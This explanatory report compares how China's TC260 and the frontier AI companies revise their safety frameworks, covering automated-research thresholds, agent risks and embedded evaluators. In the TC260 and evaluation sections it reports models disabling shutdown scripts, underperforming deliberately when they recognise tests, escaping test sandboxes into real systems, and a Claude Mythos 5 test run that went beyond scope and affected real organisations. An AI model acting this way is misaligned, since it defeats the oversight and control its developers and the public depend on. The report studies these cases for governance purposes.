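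Unlike the companies' approach, a fixed date makes it hard for the author to put off a revision that has become awkward. It also lets organisations plan for the next edition. However, the framework may not cover a danger discovered in October until eleven months later, though TC260 could deal with it sooner in a practice guide.

The companies revise their frameworks when they choose. Anthropic and OpenAI both call theirs "living documents", and Google DeepMind said in version 2.0 that it would publish substantive revisions "as appropriate". This freedom led to both Anthropic's 27-day intervals and OpenAI's gap of more than 19 months, which occurred despite OpenAI's promise of a yearly review.

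Anthropic has also tried triggers based on events instead of dates. Version 2.0 of its policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model following its initial training. Version 2.1 added a commitment to reconsider all the capability thresholds whenever the company moved up to a new set of safeguards. Such triggers would speed up reviews when AI progress speeds up, unlike a yearly date. However, they are harder for outsiders to check than a date because they depend on the company to notice and report that the trigger has been met.

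### How much AI improves between versions

An interval matters more when models improve faster. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the growth between two versions is

2^(months between versions / 3.6)

If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold (3.3 doublings) in the year between two editions of the TC260 Framework.

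Applying the current rate to older versions overstates the growth between them, because doubling used to take longer. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, published in March 2025, was about seven months. The table shows the growth at both rates.

| Interval between versions | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 days (Anthropic's shortest) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
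| 128 days (Anthropic's average) | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 233 days (Google DeepMind's average) | 2.1 times | 4.4 times |
| 365 days (TC260's yearly cycle) | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 484 days (OpenAI's only completed interval) | 4.8 times | 21 times |
| 497 days (Anthropic's 2.0 to 3.0) | 5.0 times | 23 times |

For OpenAI's interval from December 2023 to April 2025, the true figure is probably much closer to 5 than to 21. METR's own results allow a rough check for the period since then. The best time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026, which is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two figures are not strictly comparable because METR used newer and harder tasks for the later one. Still, OpenAI's current text has been in force for most of that increase.

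The table also shows that as AI progress speeds up, an unchanged schedule has to allow for more growth between editions. A yearly edition that once allowed for roughly threefold growth now has to allow for tenfold. TC260 would have to publish about every six months to get back to threefold. Google DeepMind has shortened the interval between revisions each time, from 263 days to 207, a cut of about a fifth, but the estimated doubling time has fallen by almost half.

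Binding rules take longer to come into force. China's planned mandatory standard for AI agents may take effect about two years after it is ordered. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in that time. The trend may not last that long, but the drafters would still be unwise to write the standard around the agents of 2026.

None of these figures measures danger. Most of METR's tasks are in software, and even there, a model that can handle tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. It might gain no dangerous ability, or it might cross an important threshold after the task length doubles once.

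Some parts of a framework also age more slowly than others. A capability threshold can stay useful for years. OpenAI, for example, first set a Critical level for cybersecurity almost three years before Astra reached it. Tests and safeguards go out of date much sooner. In version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. A framework can therefore be out of date on the day it is published, or still be adequate years later if its thresholds remain above what models can do and its author updates the tests elsewhere.

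## Whether the revisions kept up with what models could do

A committee can publish a new edition every year and still miss capabilities that models gained between editions. Three subjects make a fair test because TC260 and all three companies have written about them: loss of human control over AI, agents that carry out tasks by themselves, and AI that improves itself. TC260 has described these dangers in increasingly concrete terms since 2024. The companies had earlier set conditions for acting on them, but found those conditions hard to keep.

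### From a future risk to a reported one

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of human control last among its risks, under ethics, after discrimination and upheaval in the social order. The committee thought AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". The first countermeasures listed for ethical risks are filtering training data and checking outputs, which would do little to stop such a system. The list of risks has no entry for agents or for AI that improves itself.

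TC260 took loss of control more seriously in version 2.0. It now considered that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and it made preventing loss of control one of its governance principles. According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), TC260 called for people to keep the final say at critical stages and for operators to have "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The idea of a leap brought TC260 closer to self-improving AI, but still as a future scenario. The main changes that Sheehan and Singer identify concerned open-source models, social effects such as job losses, and catastrophic risks such as weapons, but not agents.

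In version 3.0, TC260 describes loss of control as having partly happened already. It lists flaws inherent in models, including taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers and refusing users' instructions. One-click control looks less reliable because, in reported cases, some models kept working by rewriting or disabling the script meant to shut them down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse.

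TC260 also describes models that escaped an isolated test environment to raise their scores and broke into real systems outside it. This description fits a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Straits Times attributes that intrusion to escaped OpenAI agents. TC260 names no company, but if it meant this case, it added the incident to the framework about two months after it happened. A yearly document can be very current on events shortly before its release.

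On self-improvement, TC260 states in the preface that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency. This is a bolder claim about the present than the committee made in 2024, and the preface gives no evidence for it. TC260 also calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human foresight and control.

Risks involving agents now have their own class. An agent may use stolen credentials or have more permissions than it needs. It may misunderstand its goal, or an attacker may hijack its plan, tamper with the tools it calls or corrupt its memory. A company using agents could recognise these practical problems, unlike the self-aware machine of version 1.0.

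### What version 3.0 asks of a developer

Under version 3.0, developers are to grade a system's risk, partly by its level of intelligence, and then choose safeguards to match. Sheehan and Singer judged the grading scheme in version 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 asked organisations to help write a formal standard on grading, so the committee evidently thought more detail was needed.

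The grading principle in version 3.0 still gives no measure of how intelligent a system must be to move up a level. The list of agent risks describes them but sets no figure, such as a task length or success rate, above which a developer should add a particular safeguard. The longest of the three appendices, at nine pages, covers managing agent risks, but it is guidance, like the rest of the framework.

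Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in 央广网's report that China urgently needed more regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. His centre helped to write version 3.0, so he had little reason to exaggerate the gap. Li Yangchun, the researcher from another drafting body, described a plan to adjust the content of tests as the technology changes. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would do spot checks.

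Some of the vagueness is therefore deliberate. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the AI law scholar Wen Yuheng prefers safeguards that follow the risks people find as they innovate to a fixed balance between safety and innovation. That makes sense for a technology that changes every few months, but it gives developers little warning of when their next model will need stronger protection.

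Four months before version 3.0, the CAC and two other agencies had issued joint opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* dates to 8 May 2026. The opinions define agents broadly, as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" in Sinocism's translation. They ask developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. They also ask that users keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These requests are more specific than a warning about loss of control, but developers could meet the request to improve with almost any progress.

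### The same subjects in the company frameworks

Anthropic's first policy addressed self-replication almost a year before TC260 mentioned the danger. It automatically required the company to apply stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and adapt without human help.

Anthropic withdrew the automatic trigger in version 2.0. It said it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that these abilities, at the level it first described, did not require the next set of safeguards. The threshold became a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests and faster preparation. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved self-replication from its list of risks with thresholds to a list of subjects for further research.

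Anthropic's current policy covers loss of control through a threshold for "misaligned" systems, meaning those that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies when people rely heavily on an AI system that has wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Because the sabotage need only be plausible, the threshold could apply early. But it has no numerical cutoff, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has crossed it. At first, a developer might satisfy the policy's recommendation simply by arguing that its models are not capable enough to carry out such sabotage.

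Once a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, the company must have safeguards against misalignment before using it on a large scale internally. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI suggested several measures, such as a monitoring AI that supervises agents' actions, but did not specify which ones it had to use. OpenAI's rule is therefore clearer than TC260's about when safeguards are required, but not much clearer about what they must be.

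Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) paired its capability levels for deceptive models with ways to detect and monitor the deception.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered AI that does AI research in their first frameworks, and Anthropic added it in its second. OpenAI's current text has the simplest numerical test. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and OpenAI can sustain that pace for several months. A superhuman research agent that fully automates AI research would also count. Anthropic set its threshold at a smaller speed-up but has had far more trouble wording it.

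### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic worried that AI might speed up its own development until progress outpaced the company's ability to test new models. The company has changed its threshold for this danger four times since introducing it.

| Version | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
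| 2.1, March 2025 | Split it in two: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and removed the entry-level threshold |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Reworded the remaining test to fit its "underlying intent" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Ruled that a constant or slowing overall rate of progress does not count |

The split gave Anthropic an early threshold and a late one. If a model could do a junior researcher's work, Anthropic would have to protect it against theft and make the case that it was not pursuing harmful goals of its own. Much stronger security would be required for a model that dramatically accelerated progress.

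Under version 3.4, a model can cross the remaining threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could double in speed, probably because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to speed it up further.

Doubling the speed of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that the combination of more computing power and better algorithms normally improves AI by a factor of *g* each year. At double speed, the yearly factor would be

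*g* × *g* = *g*²

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so *g* is 9 and the threshold is 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the research effort may produce less than twice the progress.

The July revision addressed cases where AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. If a chip shortage would cut yearly growth from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI tools bring it back up to 9-fold, then AI has made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, since 9 is 3 squared, yet the overall rate has not changed. Anthropic decided not to count this because it wanted the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and a steady rate gives less reason to expect a runaway. To meet the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without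 significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

#### A corrected measure or a moved line?

The revisions can be read as ordinary corrections. The test in version 2.2 compared progress with the average for 2018 to 2024, so a surge in spending on chips could have met it without any automation of research. The current test requires automation to be a plausible cause. Anthropic also published its reason for the July change, which a company trying to hide a weaker rule would have preferred not to do. The threshold is still stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, because OpenAI's test of pace requires a fivefold speed-up.

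Critics can point out that the line became harder to reach as Anthropic's models approached it. The company removed the entry-level threshold in February 2026, just as it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed that threshold. The current text also leaves more to Anthropic's judgement. Version 2.2 estimated normal growth at about 35-fold a year, which put the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold. The 9-fold figure in the current policy is only an illustration, so outsiders have no official baseline to check the company's conclusion against.

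Crossing the threshold would also require Anthropic to obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covered the model and had significant redactions. The company's commitments to delay development in certain competitive situations would then apply too. These consequences are milder than the mandatory safeguards in version 2.2, but they give the company a reason to prefer a high threshold.

The July change looks more like a correction to the threshold than a way to avoid it. A model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at an acceptable cost would cross the threshold even if overall progress were flat. The change therefore matters mainly when AI does a large part of the research but cannot do all of it.

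That situation could still be dangerous. In the example above, the chip shortage slows progress, and AI doubles the speed that remains. If the shortage ended and AI still doubled the speed, yearly growth would jump from 9-fold to 81-fold and reach the threshold almost at once. A company that had been reassured by the steady rate might have little time to prepare.

Anthropic's removal of the entry-level threshold for automated research in February is harder to defend, because that threshold provided the early warning. The company's main concern at that level was that AI systems might sabotage its work from inside, and the threshold for misaligned systems now covers much of this. But Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research.

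By the autumn, Anthropic was acting as if automated research was an immediate concern. The Straits Times noted that Amodei was calling for slower AI development by mid-September. In his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he promised the 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research and proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Both steps suggest that Anthropic expects to face the question of whether a model has crossed the threshold soon, though neither is a finding that one has. The most useful evidence would be Anthropic's assessment of the same model under the February, April and July wordings. If the answer was the same each time, the changes did not immediately benefit the company.

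### How late the documents were on agents

The delay on agents depends on when one thinks capable agents reached the public. OpenAI released Operator, which could use a web browser for a person, on 23 January 2025, but it was unreliable and not the first such product. Wen told CCTV News that the real shift came at the end of 2025, when models went from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The table shows the delay from both dates, using 31 December for Wen's.

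| Step | Date | After Operator | After the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic requires stronger safeguards for self-replicating models | September 2023 | 16 months before | 27 months before |
| OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment in some models it uses internally | April 2025 | 3 months | 9 months before |
| A Chinese industry association issues a standard on agent behaviour | October 2025 | 9 months | 3 months before |
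| Three Chinese agencies issue joint opinions on agents | May 2026 | 15 months | 4 months |
| TC260 issues guidelines for organisations using agents | July 2026 | 17 months | 6 months |
| TC260 gives agents their own class of risks in its framework | September 2026 | 20 months | 8 months |
| China's planned mandatory standard on agents takes effect | Mid-2028, if on schedule | 41 months | 30 months |

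TC260 was about 20 months late by the stricter measure and eight months late by Wen's. The yearly calendar added to the delay, because the shift Wen describes came about three months after version 2.0. TC260 partly compensated by publishing its guidelines for users in July instead of waiting for the September edition.

The companies' head start is less impressive than it appears in the table. Anthropic withdrew its automatic trigger for self-replication in October 2024, three months before Operator appeared, so it had only the checkpoint when agents began to spread. OpenAI's duty applies only to models that reach High in cybersecurity.

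The texts also deal with different problems. The company frameworks concentrate on agents that could contribute to a catastrophe, while TC260's list includes everyday failures such as excessive permissions and corrupted memory. A company might have addressed those failures in its product rules long before TC260 wrote about them. A fair comparison would include those rules and would probably make the companies look faster.

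Ignorance does not fully explain the Chinese delay. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) took effect on the day of its release, 11 months before version 3.0. As an industry body's own standard, it needed no government approval. At least some people in China could write requirements for agents in 2025, even if TC260 had not yet included them in its framework.

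### Why Anthropic stopped fixing tests and controls in advance

Anthropic's first policy was much more exact than its current one. For example, it required the company to use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out the model's full abilities during tests. It also required a "6× buffer", a safety margin meant to ensure that tests would raise the alarm well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic dropped both figures after 392 days. It had found that new research could make specific methods outdated, and that the science was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

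Version 2.0 also ended the use of tests chosen in advance. A fixed test may miss a danger that nobody had thought of when it was written, or flag a model that is still far from the real threshold. Anthropic therefore began to require an "affirmative case", a reasoned argument from all the available evidence that a model was far enough from the threshold. At the same time, the company specified the result its safeguards had to achieve instead of listing each measure.

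In version 3.0 Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models would need, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". It kept more concrete commitments for dangers its models already pose. For example, to stop people with basic technical training from making known biological or chemical weapons, it promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. It also promises to control who may bypass the filters and to reward people who find ways around them. Anthropic can describe a safeguard it has built and attacked for months far more precisely than one for a model that does not exist.

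Anthropic benefits from this flexibility because a vague promise is harder to break, so its explanation needs some independent support. METR's experience provides that support, because METR has no products to release but also had to adopt newer and harder tasks as models improved and fixed tests became less useful.

#### Whether anyone can write lasting detail

This history gives some support to sceptics of state standards. If the people who build the models cannot specify a test that lasts, a committee that needs nine months to revise and approve a draft is in a worse position to do so.

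Anthropic's detailed rules went out of date even though the company had the advantages that sceptics say committees lack. It could study its own models before release, draw on its own specialists and change the text without a public consultation. A better informed or faster committee would have had the same difficulty writing the same kind of rule.

Some detailed rules have lasted. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity was still usable when Astra reached it. China's national standard on generative AI could reuse the main pass marks from TC260's earlier document because TC260 had fixed only the marks and told providers to keep updating the test questions.

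That method suits banned content because the state has a fairly stable list of what models should refuse. No such list exists for automated AI research, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly, and then decide how large a difference matters. That helps explain why this threshold needed more rewriting than one about a model's ability to break into a computer system.

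TC260 could therefore add capability thresholds to its framework without waiting for perfect tests. It could describe which capabilities would require an agent to have stronger isolation or human approval, and leave the test methods to practice guides. OpenAI and Anthropic had written such conditions by the end of 2023. The lack of a settled test is a better reason to avoid false precision than to omit the thresholds entirely.

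A flexible threshold also needs someone to judge whether a model has reached it. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. Those third parties would need to understand the models well enough to find weak points in an argument written by their developers, which is harder than checking a test score against a pass mark.

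## Who has the technical knowledge to write the rules

Sceptics of state standard-setters argue that the people who understand frontier AI work for the companies that build it. That complaint covers three separate problems. Standard-setters may lack people who know how models work and how they fail. They may lack access to unreleased models and to developers' internal records. Or the science of evaluation may be too immature for anyone, including developers' own staff, to measure the danger reliably.

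To write a rule that an AI agent must be unable to switch off the software monitoring it, a committee needs engineers who know how such monitoring works. It also needs records of how real agents behave under monitoring, most of which belong to developers, and a test that an agent can't pass just by behaving well while it is being watched. The committee can hire the engineers, and a law can make developers hand over the records, but a good enough test may not exist.

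### Who drafts TC260's texts

TC260 gets much of its expertise by inviting other organisations to write with it. Its January 2026 draft guide on the safe use of AI applications lists 22 of them.

| Type of organisation | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Technical centres of ministries and regulators | 6 | Centres for broadcasting, transport, health, education and emergency management, and the CAC's data and technology centre |
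| State standards and security institutes | 6 | They include the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer-emergency centre |
| State-backed laboratories | 2 | Zhongguancun Laboratory and Shanghai AI Innovation Center |
| State banks | 2 | Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China |
| Technology companies | 6 | Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), Kuaishou and Xiaomi |

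All six technology companies develop AI models, so the group had access to people who build them. DeepSeek, which helped write the national standard on generative AI, is not named, though the list ends with "and others". The guide names 51 individual drafters without giving their employers, so outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba Cloud sent engineers who test its models or standards specialists.

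The companies' experience probably helped with the practical detail, since companies that run large AI services know which steps are feasible. Under the draft, organisations should track vulnerabilities in the software they depend on and be able to return to an older version of a system. They should also repeat their safety tests every year and after a marked change in the system's intelligence, use or scale.

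Companies that help write a document can also shape it to suit themselves. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Volcano Engine, which all sell cloud computing, helped write a document that advises on running AI in public clouds. It recommends sensible precautions that large cloud companies also sell: encryption, isolated computing environments and, for highly sensitive work, confidential computing (which protects data even while a program is using it).

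It is harder to spot what companies keep out of a text. The draft sets few pass marks of its own and has no test for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. These omissions suit the companies, but they are also reasonable in a guide for banks, schools and hospitals, few of which will ever build a frontier model. Another passage could cost companies money. Where AI could injure people, the draft encourages organisations to arrange to pay humanitarian aid immediately after a serious accident, without waiting to establish fault.

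Among the drafters, state bodies and state banks outnumber technology companies by 16 to six. But the others may have to rely on the companies' account of how a model behaves in training. Even so, a company has less room to write self-serving rules with other drafters than in a framework it writes alone.

China's more pressing shortage may be in testing. Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official and one of the 51 drafters, called in September 2026 for routine tests for poisoned data, backdoors and weak guardrails. 央广网 reported that he also wanted stronger requirements and technical tools for risks that involve AI, data security and personal information at once.

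The January draft included requirements for organisations to guard against poisoned data and, for systems that make major decisions, to look for backdoors. TC260 found people to write these requirements before China had enough testers to check compliance.

### What state institutes can test

The UK set up the first state institute for testing frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). It has evaluated them since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2025 AISI reported annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is small compared with those of the companies whose models it tests, but it is enough to employ specialists full time.

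The UK's AISI showed in 2026 that a state body can find serious problems in a leading model. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the test with Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off and deliberately left the model with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

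AISI published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own investigation of the model's behaviour in October. A government institute was telling the public about a developer's model, which is the reverse of what sceptics expect. But state testers are still learning how to do this work safely. The test caused harm outside the laboratory, and AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

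AISI also depends on developers' goodwill, because no British law requires them to provide a model before release, let alone a version without safeguards. AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot turn its findings into binding rules.

The British institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. That year, the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

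In September 2025, CAISI evaluated three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, because the company had published the models' weights. A state can test an open-weight model as soon as it is released, but by then it can no longer stop the model from spreading.

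China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and does not test models itself. It is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

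Several of its members do test models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Their tests range from checking for output that harms China's national image to checking whether a model could give advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear. Their account dates from June 2025, so China may be able to do more now.

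All three countries therefore have people who can test models, but they do not necessarily write the rules. A TC260 drafter may never see the results of a Chinese laboratory's tests of models for weapons risks, and Britain has no binding standard that could incorporate its institute's results.

### The voluntary American framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order meant to give US officials an earlier look at new models without making developers submit them. Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences or permits for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

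According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design the voluntary framework.

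Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Early drafts of the order had a longer and stricter review, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American policy.

The government told Axios on 3 August that it had finished the framework on schedule, but did not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House had told American developers that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the tests. The exemption reflects the fact that the United States has little power over foreign developers, but American companies may resent a review that their rivals avoid.

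The framework could give officials earlier access to models, but it does little to help anyone write public safety standards. It covers cyber capabilities, so officials would learn less about biological weapons or loss of control. The measurement process is also classified, and a standards committee cannot cite a secret test in a public document. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the Biden administration emphasised testing through civilian institutions, while the Trump administration is moving such work into military and intelligence systems. The NSA may come to understand frontier models very well without CAISI or the states learning much from its work.

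The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 would be subject to export controls, and Anthropic disabled access to both models worldwide while it consulted officials. A government that can do this does not need a licensing law to make developers cooperate. But blocking a model takes much less technical knowledge than writing a rule that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones.

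### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic help distinguish the effects of limited access from those of limited evaluation science. During the year, METR's specialists went from reading Anthropic's reports to working inside the company. If access were the main obstacle, this should have removed most of their uncertainty.

The reviews concern Anthropic's Risk Reports. The second report, published in August, is 186 pages long. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

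#### The October review of misalignment

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers had little other access and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reassurance will weaken as models improve. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public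 evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk if there was one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) helps to explain why. The company acknowledges that it might be underestimating its models' hidden abilities and how often they recognise tests, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. A model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. A safe model and a deceptive one could then get the same result, and repeating the test would not tell them apart.

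#### Automated research: from February to November

Anthropic had trouble measuring automated AI research too. In February 2026 it acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its entry-level threshold had become more subjective. Its models scored so well on its automated tests that the results no longer showed they were safely below the threshold, and it relied partly on its own staff's opinions.

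METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic was expected to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review. Outside specialists could therefore improve the company's reasoning, but they could not supply the missing measurements. By August, models scored so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the results could no longer be used to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

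METR then got much deeper access, with staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined work equaled that of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

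METR used this access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public and private reports also differed in confidence. The company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company privately considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's current threshold for automated research depends partly on a doubling in the pace of progress. A standard-setter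 who read only the public report would have thought the company was more certain than it was that the pace had not doubled.

Even with this access, METR could not measure the pace of progress precisely. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Depending on how METR analysed the scores, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace.

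METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the difference: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR's staff also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A standards committee cannot expect to write a precise test for something that specialists with this much access have to guess.

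### Embedded evaluators

METR's work at Anthropic is an early example of embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can also check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and identify its blind spots.

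Embedded evaluators would help most with models that the public never sees. On 15 July 2026, the date its August Risk Report covers, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. A state institute that tests models shortly before release might have missed it. Also, some mistakes can be found only in internal records. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that one of its classifiers for dangerous content had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

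Amodei made embedded evaluators the first of three steps in his September 2026 plan for building AI more carefully. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Other developers may therefore follow, and some have already given outside evaluators some access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment, run with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes.

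#### Independence and authority

Six METR employees now have this access, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). These terms improve on those of the October review, but the company can still require the employees to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

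In the acceleration study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's own conclusions depended on it. Readers, including standards committees, therefore know that important evidence exists but cannot check it. Some of this secrecy is justified, because details about computing and training are commercially valuable and other information could help attackers.

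Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some employees of AI companies, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, which might require an accountant to decline an audit.

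The essay appeared in September, before METR's October and November reviews, which criticised Anthropic more sharply than one would expect from a captured evaluator. SE Gyges has a stronger case on authority. A bank supervisor acts under laws that the bank cannot repeal, while METR can publish a warning but cannot delay a model, and relies on access that Anthropic granted voluntarily and could withdraw.

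A further problem is that the other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has financial ties to Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation of its own models. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet. A government could provide it through a levy on developers, so that an evaluator's income would not depend on pleasing the company it examines.

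Nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they must report it. A state standard-setter could usefully start there, because it can write rules on access, conflicts of interest and reporting without a perfect test for dangerous capabilities. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed the importance of evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

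### Which shortages money and law can fix

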